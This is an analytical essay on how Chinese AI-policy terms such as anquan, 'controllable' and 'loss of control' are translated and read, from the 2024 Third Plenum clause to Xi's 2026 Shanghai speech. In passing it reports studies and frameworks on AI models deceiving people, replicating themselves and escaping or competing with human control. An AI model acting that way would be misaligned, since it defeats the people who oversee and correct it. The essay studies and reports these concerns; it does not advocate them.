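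Three other contributors to DigiChina's 2025 forum were more cautious about reading restraint into the official texts. Helen Toner of CSET noted that Xinhua's report mentioned neither AGI nor large language models, and that the expert who lectured the Politburo came from an older branch of AI research. But she allowed that the Party might be avoiding these subjects only in front of outsiders. Costigan thought officials were "tacitly supportive" of AGI if it was useful to the economy and had basic safety mechanisms. Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan, went furthest. He summed up the Chinese leaders' position as "game on for AI supremacy" and thought they probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat.

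Triolo's and Loke's readings can be combined. Chinese leaders can be determined to beat the United States in AI while believing that the outcome depends on factories, hospitals and chip plants. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, compared the Chinese plan with America's AI Action Plan and found that both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to develop it faster and spread its use. His comparison supports the race narrative's claim that the two countries are rivals in AI, but not the argument that the United States should start a Manhattan Project for AI because China already has.

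Whether China lets its companies release their best models openly may be better evidence of its intentions than any of the disputed phrases, because a government that expected AGI to decide a struggle for world power would have little reason to allow it. In Shanghai, the heads of the laboratories told Graylin that officials had not pressured them to stop these releases. The same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Graylin could not tell whether the laboratories had not yet heard of the plan, officials still disagreed about it, or the limits would be narrower than the reports implied.

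## The Third Plenum's "AI safety supervision system"

People who believe China is racing have used most of the phrases discussed so far. Those who hope for cooperation on AI safety favor a twelve-character reform calling for an "AI safety supervision system." It appears in the decision that the CPC Central Committee adopted at its Third Plenum in July 2024, which also called for improving the whole-nation system. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, the decision runs to 50 pages and contains 300 reforms, all due by 2029.

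| 建立 | 人工智能 | 安全 | 监管 | 制度 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *jianli* | *rengong zhineng* | *anquan* | *jianguan* | *zhidu* |
| establish | artificial intelligence | safety, security | supervise and regulate | system, set of rules |

English-language readers soon had several versions of the clause. Bloomberg's *highlights of china cpc third plenums resolution on reforms* (2024) translated it on the day the text came out, and the Party supplied an official translation. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, quoted the official version and then gave a more literal one of his own. Two weeks later, the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, used nearly the same words as Sheehan's translation. CSIS's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* translated part of an official study guide to the decision. Two Chinese economists, Zhang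 and Li (2025), gave their article about the clause the English title *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

| Source | Rendering |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg | "AI security supervision system" |
| CPC Central Committee, official English | "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
| Sheehan | "an AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
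| China Media Project | "AI safety supervision and regulation system" |
| CSIS | "an AI security regulatory system"; in a heading, "a regulatory system for AI safety" |
| Zhang and Li | "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System" |

The official translation's "oversight" sounds mild, but the same translation uses "oversight system" for 监管制度 in the decision's chapter on the environment, where it means the rules for factories and other fixed sources of pollution, "centered on emissions permits". The Chinese term is therefore broad enough to include licensing, though it doesn't necessarily imply it. Zhang and Li's "regulator" is probably a slip for "regulatory", and it misleads in the other direction because an English reader would expect a new agency. *Zhidu* means rules and procedures, which existing agencies can administer.

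In the article on public safety, the Central Committee used *jianli* ("establish") only for the AI system, which comes last. In every other item, it wanted to improve or strengthen something China already had. Chinese regulators had been issuing binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots since 2022, but the drafters evidently did not think those rules amounted to a safety system.

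The wording predated the Third Plenum. The China Media Project traced the idea to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, but the State Council had used almost the same words as a heading in its 2017 plan, 建立人工智能安全监管和评估体系 ("establish a system for AI safety supervision and evaluation"). Under that heading, the plan discussed AI's effects on national security and state secrets, among other things. In 2024, the phrase appeared in a higher-ranking document and in a different context.

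### "Safety" and "security"

English speakers tend to use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against enemies. *Anquan* covers both, and the word before it usually shows which one a writer means. 食品安全 (food safety) means protecting people from bad food, and 网络安全 (cybersecurity) means protecting networks from attackers. 人工智能安全 (AI *anquan*) could refer to protecting people from an AI system or protecting the system from hackers.

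Each English word also has associations that the Chinese lacks. "AI safety" is the name of a research field, and many people in it worry that a powerful system could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. A reader from that field will associate "AI safety supervision system" with tests for such dangers. "AI security" suggests stolen models, cyberattacks and, in China's case, censorship. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more attention to crime and national security. The institute's usual Chinese name, 人工智能安全研究所, can translate either English name.

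In August 2024 Sheehan called this an "unfortunate linguistic ambiguity". He wrote "safety/security" where he could not tell which sense a Chinese writer intended. This is awkward, but it shows readers that the translator had a choice.

The Party's translators had to choose seven times in the article that contains the clause.

| Chinese | Official English |
|---|---|
| 公共安全 | "public security" |
| 大安全 | "overall safety" |
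| 安全生产 | "workplace safety" |
| 食品药品安全 | "food and drug safety" |
| 生物安全 | "biosafety and biosecurity" |
| 网络安全 | "cybersecurity" |
| 人工智能安全 | "the safety of artificial intelligence" |

For biology, the translators used both "safety" and "security", since a laboratory can leak a virus by accident and a terrorist can steal one. They could have done the same for AI. "Safety" is still a reasonable choice, because much of the list concerns accidents. "Public security" is a worse choice for the whole article, because English readers associate it with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The article covers disasters, factories, food and disease, and policing and organized crime are in the next one.

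### Where the clause stands

The article is in the decision's thirteenth chapter, on national security. Just before it, the Central Committee called for better coordination, laws and early warning across national security. The article first covers major emergencies and disaster relief, then workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biological hazards. Its last sentence is 加强网络安全体制建设，建立人工智能安全监管制度, a call for stronger cybersecurity institutions followed by one for the new AI supervision system.

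Sheehan based his hopeful reading on this position. He inferred that the Party meant large threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He also said "with confidence" that the clause did not refer to what chatbots write, because the Central Committee dealt with generative AI separately. Bloomberg's list has a separate item on managing generative AI, next to the one on internet management.

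The argument is good, but the punctuation weakens it a little, because a full stop separates AI from biological hazards and only a comma separates it from cybersecurity. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main cybersecurity regulator, also controls what people may publish online. If the drafters expected the CAC to run the new system, dangerous AI and forbidden content would be harder to keep separate in practice than in the text.

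### What officials were told it meant

Party publishers under the Propaganda and Organization departments compiled the study guide to help officials carry out the decision. Question 97 is why China must establish the system. CSIS's translators used "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer, although the Chinese term is the same in both. They also translated the name of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit as "AI Security Summit".

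The compilers answered that AI was developing quickly, that good economic growth required it to be safe, and that China should help lead the world's governance of AI. They took their list of possible harms almost word for word from the 2017 plan: changes to employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. They did not explain what had alarmed the leadership since ChatGPT's release.

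Elsewhere in the answer, the compilers warned of risks that are hard to foresee, and wanted China to learn from the human habit of "development first, governance later". They also wrote that 通用人工智能, "represented by" large models and generative AI, had made breakthrough progress. Here the term can only mean general-purpose AI, since nobody in Beijing was announcing in 2024 that AGI had arrived. This usage is relevant to reading the plan for 2026 to 2030, which contains the same term.

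The compilers ended by opposing 小院高墙 in AI, which CSIS translated as "walled gardens". The Chinese phrase is the standard translation of "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's description of its controls on technology exports. "Walled gardens" suggests app stores to an American reader, so the reference to export controls is lost. This matters to anyone who cites the clause in favor of cooperation, because the compilers joined cooperation on AI safety to a complaint about American chip policy.

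On August 12, 2024, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen told Xinhua what the decision meant for his agency, the regulator most likely to run the new system. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he wanted stronger Chinese models, more computing power, guidance for applications, and a "bottom line" on safety or security. He grouped testing standards, emergency plans, and measures on personal data and fake information under that bottom line.

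Zhang and Li, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also found an economic purpose in the system, which neither "safety" nor "security" would suggest to an English reader. Their abstract describes the system as both a way to deal with risk and an early move to remove institutional constraints and release new growth. They want government to lead, with help from markets and communities, and regulation to serve development.

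### Two readings from 2024

Sheehan hedged his hopeful reading heavily. He wrote that the clause raised as many questions as it answered, and that the follow-up texts sent mixed signals. The study guide, which he called an official explainer, did not mention the dangers that Western safety researchers stress. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* came much closer, calling for "frontier safety technology" and for safe and controllable large models. He concluded that the Party planned to act against large threats to the public, but that it was unclear exactly which ones. He also thought Chinese leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States.

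He put the point more strongly that September in an interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), saying the clause was the first direct reference to AI safety in such a high-level document, "used in reference to public safety rather than content safety". The qualification is needed because the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 had already called for faster innovation in 人工智能安全 technology, but in a passage about cybersecurity.

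Other people who follow AI safety read the clause as Sheehan did. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024, treats the clause as making AI safety a national priority, in the same class as biological hazards and natural disasters. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, presented the clause to foreign researchers as well. The speaker had just told them that a senior official of China's legislature seemed to prefer existing rules and local trials to a new national law, so the talk included a reason for caution along with the good news.

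The China Media Project's article was more skeptical, mainly in its emphasis. In September 2024 a standards committee under the CAC, known as TC260, had released the first version of an AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), and the article used it as a guide to what the plenum's system would look like. Many of the risks in the framework were familiar from the CAC's other work. Models "hallucinate", stating false things as fact, and "poisoned" training data can make them produce harmful text. Either problem could spread fake news or damage "ideological security" (意识形态安全), the Party's term for protecting its own doctrine from rivals.

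The same article reported that TC260 also considered a machine that reproduces itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. It called this scenario "the final flourish on a lengthy list". That describes the list fairly, but the article's translations make the framework look more like a manual for controlling chatbots than it was. The article rendered the framework's two main headings as "endemic generative AI risks" and "application generative AI risks". The Chinese terms refer to AI in general, and both contain *anquan* ("safety"), which the translations omit.

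The link between the clause and the framework was also an inference. When TC260 published the framework's second version in 2025, it said it had written the first to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The inference was still sensible, since a technical committee under the CAC was bound to supply much of any system China built. Sheehan's evidence showed what kind of danger the Central Committee had listed alongside AI, and the China Media Project's evidence showed what the people who would write the rules were used to worrying about.

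### From twelve characters to Xi Jinping's fears

In late August 2024, *The Economist* ran an article headlined "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?" A "doomer" is someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity. The article used the plenum's clause and the study guide as clues to Xi's thinking, though it also described China's elite as divided over AI.

It quoted the guide's call to abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. The Chinese is 粗放增长, which CSIS translated as "extensive growth", an economist's term for growth that comes from using more labor, capital and materials instead of using them better. Chinese officials have complained about this kind of growth in coal mines and steel mills for decades. "Uninhibited" makes a stock criticism of wasteful industry sound like a warning about recklessness in laboratories.

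The China Media Project introduced its interview with Sheehan by saying that Chinese officials were coming to terms with AI's "existential capabilities". Sheehan had written in August that it was unclear which risks the Party had in mind, but in the September interview he said that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents referred "quite specifically" to AI escaping human control or to very large-scale catastrophes. Still, he answered "we don't really know" when Colville asked what China's top leaders understood about AI.

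That answer is right for July 2024. The Central Committee adopted the clause collectively, as one of 300 reforms. Xi explained the decision separately, and Bloomberg's notes on his explanation mention national security but not AI. "Safety" is a sound translation and did little harm by itself. Readers went wrong by giving too much weight to a few words in a long list, which they took as evidence of Xi's own thinking.

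### What China built afterward

Sheehan had said in advance that the strongest sign of serious intent would be a Chinese institution like the British and American AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models. At the AI summit in France in February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched a body that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's self-described counterpart to those institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name replaces "research network" with "association" and puts safety before development, a small change in order that suits each name to its audience.

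AI safety also began to appear in the kinds of documents that Sheehan's reading would predict. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found it in public-safety and emergency plans early that year, and the more extreme risks in plans for technical standards. In April Xi told the Politburo to "improve" the regulation of AI (完善人工智能监管体制机制). In the Chinese report of the session, that phrase does not include *anquan*, and its verb is no longer "establish". Xi did use *anquan* to describe the direction AI should take, and Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translated it as "safe".

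The second version of the governance framework, released in September 2025, is the best evidence for the hopeful reading. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it with the first. TC260 now warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. It also placed human control at the top of a new list of principles and suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote in a Chinese explainer that the new version had brought "existential risks" into policy considerations.

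TC260 seems to have meant the framework more for Chinese developers and regulators than for foreign audiences. It released the framework during a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meeting the following week. Within four months, the first version had led to a draft list of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by late 2025. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

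But neither version is binding. Sheehan and Singer found that controlling politically sensitive content had been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they did not expect that to change. The standards in force covered labels but not tests for bioweapons knowledge. They judged that China still gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

Translators had not settled on "safety" or "security" by then either. TC260's own English version of the framework has "AI Safety" in the title. *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), an English article about the "AI+" policy published that same month in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, has "Safe" in its headline but uses "security governance" in the text.

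The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the closest Chinese lawmakers have come to the plenum's clause. Its article on AI commits the state to strengthening 安全监管, the same four characters as in the plenum decision, and to supporting AI research, training data and computing power. The article does not name a test that models must pass or a regulator to run it.

In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* observes that this wording was nearly the same as the year before, except that AI now had its own sentence, and that it did not suggest a general AI law was imminent. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was more specific. In 2025 it had spoken of "integrating safety and ethics" into research and applications. In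 2026 it wanted to advance legislation and speed up building an "AI safety risk prevention and control framework". The reference to speeding up suggests that the work had begun, but that the agency did not consider it finished twenty months after the plenum.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 says far more about AI safety than its predecessor. The State Council called for managing risk over the whole life of an AI system through safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which are methods used to manage disasters such as floods and epidemics. It also called for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments, which are the CAC's existing tools. The only dangers it named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, all of which come from internet regulation. In 2024, Sheehan had said that deepfakes would fall outside the concept of AI safety he saw in Chinese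 policy documents.

### The clause as evidence

In July 2024, an American official could have cited the clause to show that the Party leadership counted AI among the hazards a government must protect the public from, and that it thought China still lacked a system for doing so. The clause was evidence against the claim that Chinese leaders cared only about winning, but it didn't show which hazards they feared most or give any reason to expect China to slow down.

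By 2026 the clause supports a stronger claim because of later developments. China has an institution that foreign testers can talk to, and a body under its main internet regulator has published technical guidance on weapons and human control. Anyone proposing to exchange methods for testing dangerous models can now name specific Chinese counterparts, which was hardly possible two years earlier. There is still little evidence that Beijing will accept binding limits on its most advanced models, since its binding rules on AI deal mainly with content.

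Xi's public remarks in July 2026 are a more direct source on the leadership's own fears than the plenum's twelve characters. He spoke of AI "loss of control" (失控), a term less ambiguous than *anquan*, though specialists writing for DigiChina still disagreed with any simple reading of it.

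## "Safety", "controllable" and "loss of control" from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a voluntary pledge to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI, among other commitments. The pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (人工智能安全承诺), came nineteen months before Xi Jinping spoke of AI "loss of control". One English copy translates DeepSeek's Chinese name literally as "DeepQuest", so a reader who searches that copy for "DeepSeek" may wrongly conclude that it didn't sign.

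The signers made six commitments. They would put someone in charge of safety, test models before release, protect data, secure the hardware and software that models run on, publish what the models can and cannot do, and research frontier risks.

### The pledge as a sign of consensus

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the pledge was good news. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he saw in it "a surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries about the need for safeguards. He compared it with the Seoul Commitments of May 2024, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others promised steps against catastrophic risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had signed those commitments.

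The two documents have much in common, including some identical wording. Both include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Singer inferred from the similarities that the Chinese drafters had worked from the Seoul text. He also thought Beijing often prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in "Party-speak", which would make the pledge a kind of translation.

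If so, the drafters left out the most important part, which was the Seoul signers' commitment to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and decide what they would do if a model reached them. The Chinese companies promised only to set "realistic safety risk baselines". In the Chinese text of a 2025 revision, the phrase is 符合实际需求的安全风险基线, "safety risk baselines that meet practical needs". A company could set such a baseline without deciding what would make a model too dangerous to release. Singer acknowledged the difference and suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive to a government trying to encourage its AI industry.

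He was less careful about the testing. He said both sets of commitments promised red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the Chinese pledge doesn't specify what the testers should look for. It prioritizes a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and its performance in fields such as education, healthcare and law. The "uncontrollable elements" appear in the last commitment, on research, which lists them with bias and discrimination as possible problems in AI agents and robots.

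Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, seemed to go further than Singer in July 2025, when he used the headline "China cares about the same safety risks as us" in *Import AI 422*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2025). He was writing about a study by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, not about the pledge. Its researchers had tested about 20 Chinese and Western models for abilities such as helping with biological weapons, deceiving people and copying themselves to other machines. Clark found "almost a 1:1 overlap" between these risks and those that American companies report on.

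In the text, Clark claimed only that there was "some agreement across Chinese and Western researchers about what to study", which is a fair description of the study. The headline presented one laboratory's choice of tests as the concerns of a country, and people who quote Clark usually quote the headline.

### Two thousand questions

Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to Singer and Clark. He pointed to standards that the CAC, China's internet regulator, had released in March 2025 and that were due to take effect that November. The standards require developers to filter their training data and test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least monthly. They also list 31 主要安全风险, "main safety risks". Western testers would recognize some of these, but the first group consists of violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity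 and social stability".

A body closely involved in drafting the standards also helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named no programs and instead described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's chatbot named some but also praised the government's efforts.

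Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standards. Colville concluded that the standards were probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" mainly meant in the pledge, with the regime's political security coming first.

He is right about the tests that matter most to a Chinese company, because it cannot legally launch a model without filing it with the CAC and meeting the regulator's standards. The pledge's vagueness also supports his argument, because a company that asks its chatbot 2,000 questions about Taiwan and socialism has done a kind of red-teaming and could plausibly say it had kept its promise.

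But companies have an obvious reason to help write rules they will have to follow, so their part in the standards is weak evidence of what they meant by a voluntary pledge. The Shanghai study also shows that some Chinese researchers use *anquan* for much more than censorship. It reported that Alibaba's Qwen models carried the greatest risk of uncontrolled self-replication, an awkward finding about one of the country's leading companies. Clark had noticed that the study did not include the tests of Party doctrine that many Chinese companies run. He and Colville therefore disagree less than the headline suggests.

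In July 2025, CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions, issued a new version of the pledge, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The Chinese title still has the single word *anquan*, but the English now has both "security" and "safety". The translators also rendered 安全治理, "safety governance", as "safety, security and governance", which reads as three separate things.

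The commitment on frontier research no longer mentions "uncontrollable elements". It now includes a promise to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景). The new wording is closer to Western worries about criminals and terrorists, but further from the worry that an AI system might escape control. The new version adds a commitment to international cooperation on AI safety.

### Xi's speech in Chinese and English

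Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. The Chinese text is Xi (2026), *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*. Xinhua issued the official English translation, Xi (2026), *Full text*, the same day. Yunnan province's foreign affairs office posted a version with the official English under each Chinese paragraph. Sheehan added 29 notes to the official English within days and called the notes a first draft.

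| Chinese | Official English | Closer to the Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 安全如何保障 | "How to ensure security" | how can safety/security be guaranteed |
| 安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | safe/secure and controllable |
| 筑牢安全底线 | "strengthen the line of security" | make the safety bottom line firm |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | "always under human control" | always under human control |
| 发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | gives equal weight to development and safety/security |
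| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | safe/secure, reliable and controllable |

Sheehan found it "mildly interesting" that the official translators chose "security" for the first phrase, and said that Chinese AI documents switch between "security" and "safety" without much logic. The newsletter Sinocism published a different translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), which was made by the AI model Claude and edited by a person. It uses "how is safety to be guaranteed", which suits the question better because Xi was asking what happens when algorithms take part in decisions.

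Using "security" throughout the paragraph on risk helps English readers see that Xi used the same word for what he wanted and for what he objected to. He ended the paragraph by opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security (国家安全) too far, a complaint about the United States. "Line of security", however, suggests a row of guards. 底线 means a bottom line, a minimum that must hold whatever else happens, and Sheehan noted that "bottom-line thinking" is a common theme when Chinese officials discuss national security.

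The English version of the last phrase in the table omits a word, apparently without anyone noticing. Xi wanted AI to be *kekao* (可靠), "reliable", as well as safe and controllable. "Safe, secure and controllable" translates *anquan* twice, as "safe" and "secure", and leaves out *kekao*.

### Equal weight

发展和安全并重 is a standard formula, though other documents use 与 instead of 和 for "and". *Bingzhong* (并重) means to give two things equal weight, in this case development and *anquan*. The official English treats development only as the context in which China "lays great emphasis" on safety and security, so Xi sounds more cautious than he does in Chinese.

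Sheehan noticed that the translators had departed from the formula, but in his own note he translated it as "equal emphasis on safety and security". This must be a slip, because the Chinese he printed beside it begins with 发展, "development". Anyone who relied on his note would think Xi was balancing two kinds of protection.

Chinese readers did not have this difficulty. A Fudan University summary of an article by Jiang Tianjiao, who teaches there, describes Xi's speech as calling for a balance between development and *anquan* (平衡发展与安全). Even the official translation keeps this balance in the next sentence, where Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The Shanghai laboratory in Clark's newsletter has a similar principle, the "AI-45° Law", under which capability and safety should rise together along a 45-degree line on a graph.

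The formula doesn't settle what officials should do when the two goals conflict. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the emphasis has shifted back and forth between growth and control since 2017, depending on how strong Chinese leaders thought the country was in technology and the economy. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group explained Xi's attention to risk similarly. In Lu's view, officials treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, officials have more reason to address it and to show foreign customers that they are doing so.

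### "Controllable" and "loss of control"

*Kekong* (可控) means "can be controlled" and *shikong* (失控) means "to lose control". Neither the Chinese words nor their English equivalents specify who should have control or of what. But English-speaking AI safety researchers have made "loss of control" a technical term for a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An accurate translation can therefore lead those researchers to read the technical meaning into Xi's speech.

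Sheehan's notes describe how the meaning of "controllable" has changed. In the 2010s, Chinese officials used it for a vague idea of state or national control over the technology, so an official who asked for "controllable" software might well have meant software from a Chinese supplier. In the early 2020s, the word also began to cover human control over AI in general. More recently, officials have applied it to industrial machinery run by AI. In the DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, added political control and cybersecurity to these meanings.

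"Loss of control" has a shorter history in Xi's speeches. Arcesati traced it to a Politburo session in January 2026, where Xi was discussing future technologies as a whole. She knew of no earlier case of him applying it to AI specifically. He used it near the end of his Shanghai speech, in a sentence with four parts. Sheehan had Claude translate the sentence more literally and set the result beside the official translation.

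| Chinese | Official English | Literal version, by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 技术发展越是一日千里 | "With AI advancing at a staggering speed" | "The faster artificial intelligence technology develops" |
| 方向越要正确锚定 | "we must ensure its development is for the positive" | "the more precisely its direction must be anchored" |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | "make its oversight and governance precise and effective" | "the more accurately the scale and measure of regulatory governance must be grasped" |
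| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | "the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must be improved" |

Sheehan thought the official English version was not "fundamentally misleading", which is fair, but it drops the Chinese sentence's repeated *yue* (越), meaning "the more ... the more". In the Chinese, preventing loss of control becomes more urgent the faster AI develops. In the official English, speed is only the background, and China will "constantly" refine its measures however fast AI moves. A reader looking for a sign that Beijing might tighten its rules after a sudden advance would find it much more easily in the Chinese.

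The third part gives less support to people who want strict regulation, and Xi did not suggest slowing AI down. *Chidu* (尺度) means a measure or degree, and grasping it accurately means regulating neither too little nor too much.

Just before this sentence, Xi quoted an old saying that the wise change with the times. Sheehan took it to mean that the whole speech described the current plan, which the leadership would revise if the technology changed enough, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. He also warned against assuming that 失控 meant loss of *human* control. But whatever Xi meant, Chinese officials and researchers can use his words, for example by quoting them in a grant application for research on how to keep AI systems from escaping control.

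Xi also told his audience to take seriously AI's 内生和衍生风险. The official English translation is "inherent and secondary risks", while Reuters used "intrinsic and derivative". Sheehan traced the two terms to the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2025, in which the inherent risks include flaws in models and algorithms. Arcesati thought this might show that Xi was worried about the design of the models. But she saw no clear evidence that Chinese leaders shared the international safety community's concern about alignment, which is whether an AI system's goals match those of the people who built it.

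The same paragraph contains another promising phrase, "emergency response". Sheehan cautioned safety researchers about it because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content.

### Two reports from Shanghai

The press treated Xi's speech as friendly. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), published in Fortune, highlighted his line about a symphony of global cooperation. Xi had contrasted this symphony with a solo by one country, so his offer of cooperation included a complaint about the United States.

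Safety researchers at the conference were pleased instead by Xi's comments on safety. Graylin and colleagues include an account by Paul Triolo, who heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that the comments "could have been written by me". Triolo called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking". He wrote that *anquan* in China had more often meant public safety and social stability, and that this was beginning to change. As evidence, he mostly cited the work of institutions. The Shanghai laboratory was building tools to evaluate advanced models and AI agents, and a Beijing institute led by Zeng Yi was working on catastrophic and even existential risks.

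Alvin Wang Graylin reported nearly the opposite from the same conference. His contacts close to China's regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and information control. They paid little attention to biological or chemical misuse. The companies largely ignored loss of control and treated safety as compliance with rules. Graylin thought that proposals about AI escaping human control were "unlikely to gain traction" in China, and that proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists would do better.

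Both accounts are probably accurate, because the two men were describing different people. Triolo's examples are mostly researchers, who use *anquan* much as their foreign colleagues use "safety". Graylin's sources knew the regulators, who decide what companies must do. For now, the regulators' meaning has more effect on Chinese products, since Triolo conceded there was little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory had any legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected this to change somewhat, telling DigiChina that the speech would probably lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies could publish.

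### Essays that are not about runaway machines

Two days before the speech, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026) under the pen name Wen Ping. Some of it sounds like a warning about an AI takeover. Wen wrote that machines should not become "a force that dominates humans" and that human thought should remain the master of AI.

The context is Marx's theory of alienation, in which people end up serving the things they have made. Wen feared that people would give up their own judgment to algorithms, that workers would become appendages of data systems, and that AI would distribute opportunities by rules the public could neither understand nor question. Wen's remedies are ethics reviews, legal liability for companies and public education. Arcesati took the essay as a sign that the Party might be adopting a broader idea of human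 control that includes preserving human judgment. A system that obeyed its owners perfectly could still cause all of these serious problems.

The essay also illustrates the difficulty of translating *anquan* (安全). It ends by quoting Xi's July 8 call to 统筹发展和安全 and to make technology 安全可控. Sinocism's translation, which Claude drafted, uses both "security" and "safe" for *anquan* in the same sentence, with "coordinate development and security" for the first phrase and "safe and controllable" for the second. Nine days later, the official translators used "secure and controllable" for the second phrase.

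In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI risks. Reuters covered it in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. The title misrepresents the essay, at least as Reuters described it, because Chen warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could threaten China's critical information infrastructure, and he wanted stronger AI security. Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime.

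"Security" is the right word for most of this. Chen runs China's main civilian intelligence service, so one would expect him to worry about foreign powers and threats to the Party. A week later, AFP ran a more accurate headline, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). The story quoted Kevin Xu, an American investor, who saw "more similarities than differences" between China and the United States on AI safety. That may be true, since American officials also worry about cyberattacks, but it is a different similarity from the one Clark found in the Shanghai study.

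### Passages that plainly concern human control

Some Chinese passages, such as Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control", are about humans losing control of AI however one translates *anquan*. The word for "human" is *renlei* (人类), humankind, so the phrase can't mean control by the Party or by Chinese suppliers. Sheehan believes this wording first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee under the science ministry, and Xi adopted it in his Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. Xi did not explain how humans might lose control, and the sentence would also cover something as modest as requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions.

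TC260's governance frameworks are more explicit. The 2024 version already described a machine that copies itself and competes with humans for control, and in 2025 the committee added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence. According to an expert commentary later published on the CAC's website and reported by AsiaOne, the framework's principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Colville's evidence about censorship is sound, but it doesn't account for these passages.

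The rules for AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026 are harder to classify. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. The phrase probably refers to an agent that malfunctions while doing its job, such as one that orders the wrong goods or deletes files. But the measures in the rules would also be useful against a more dangerous system. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

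## What advocates of racing and of cooperation choose to translate

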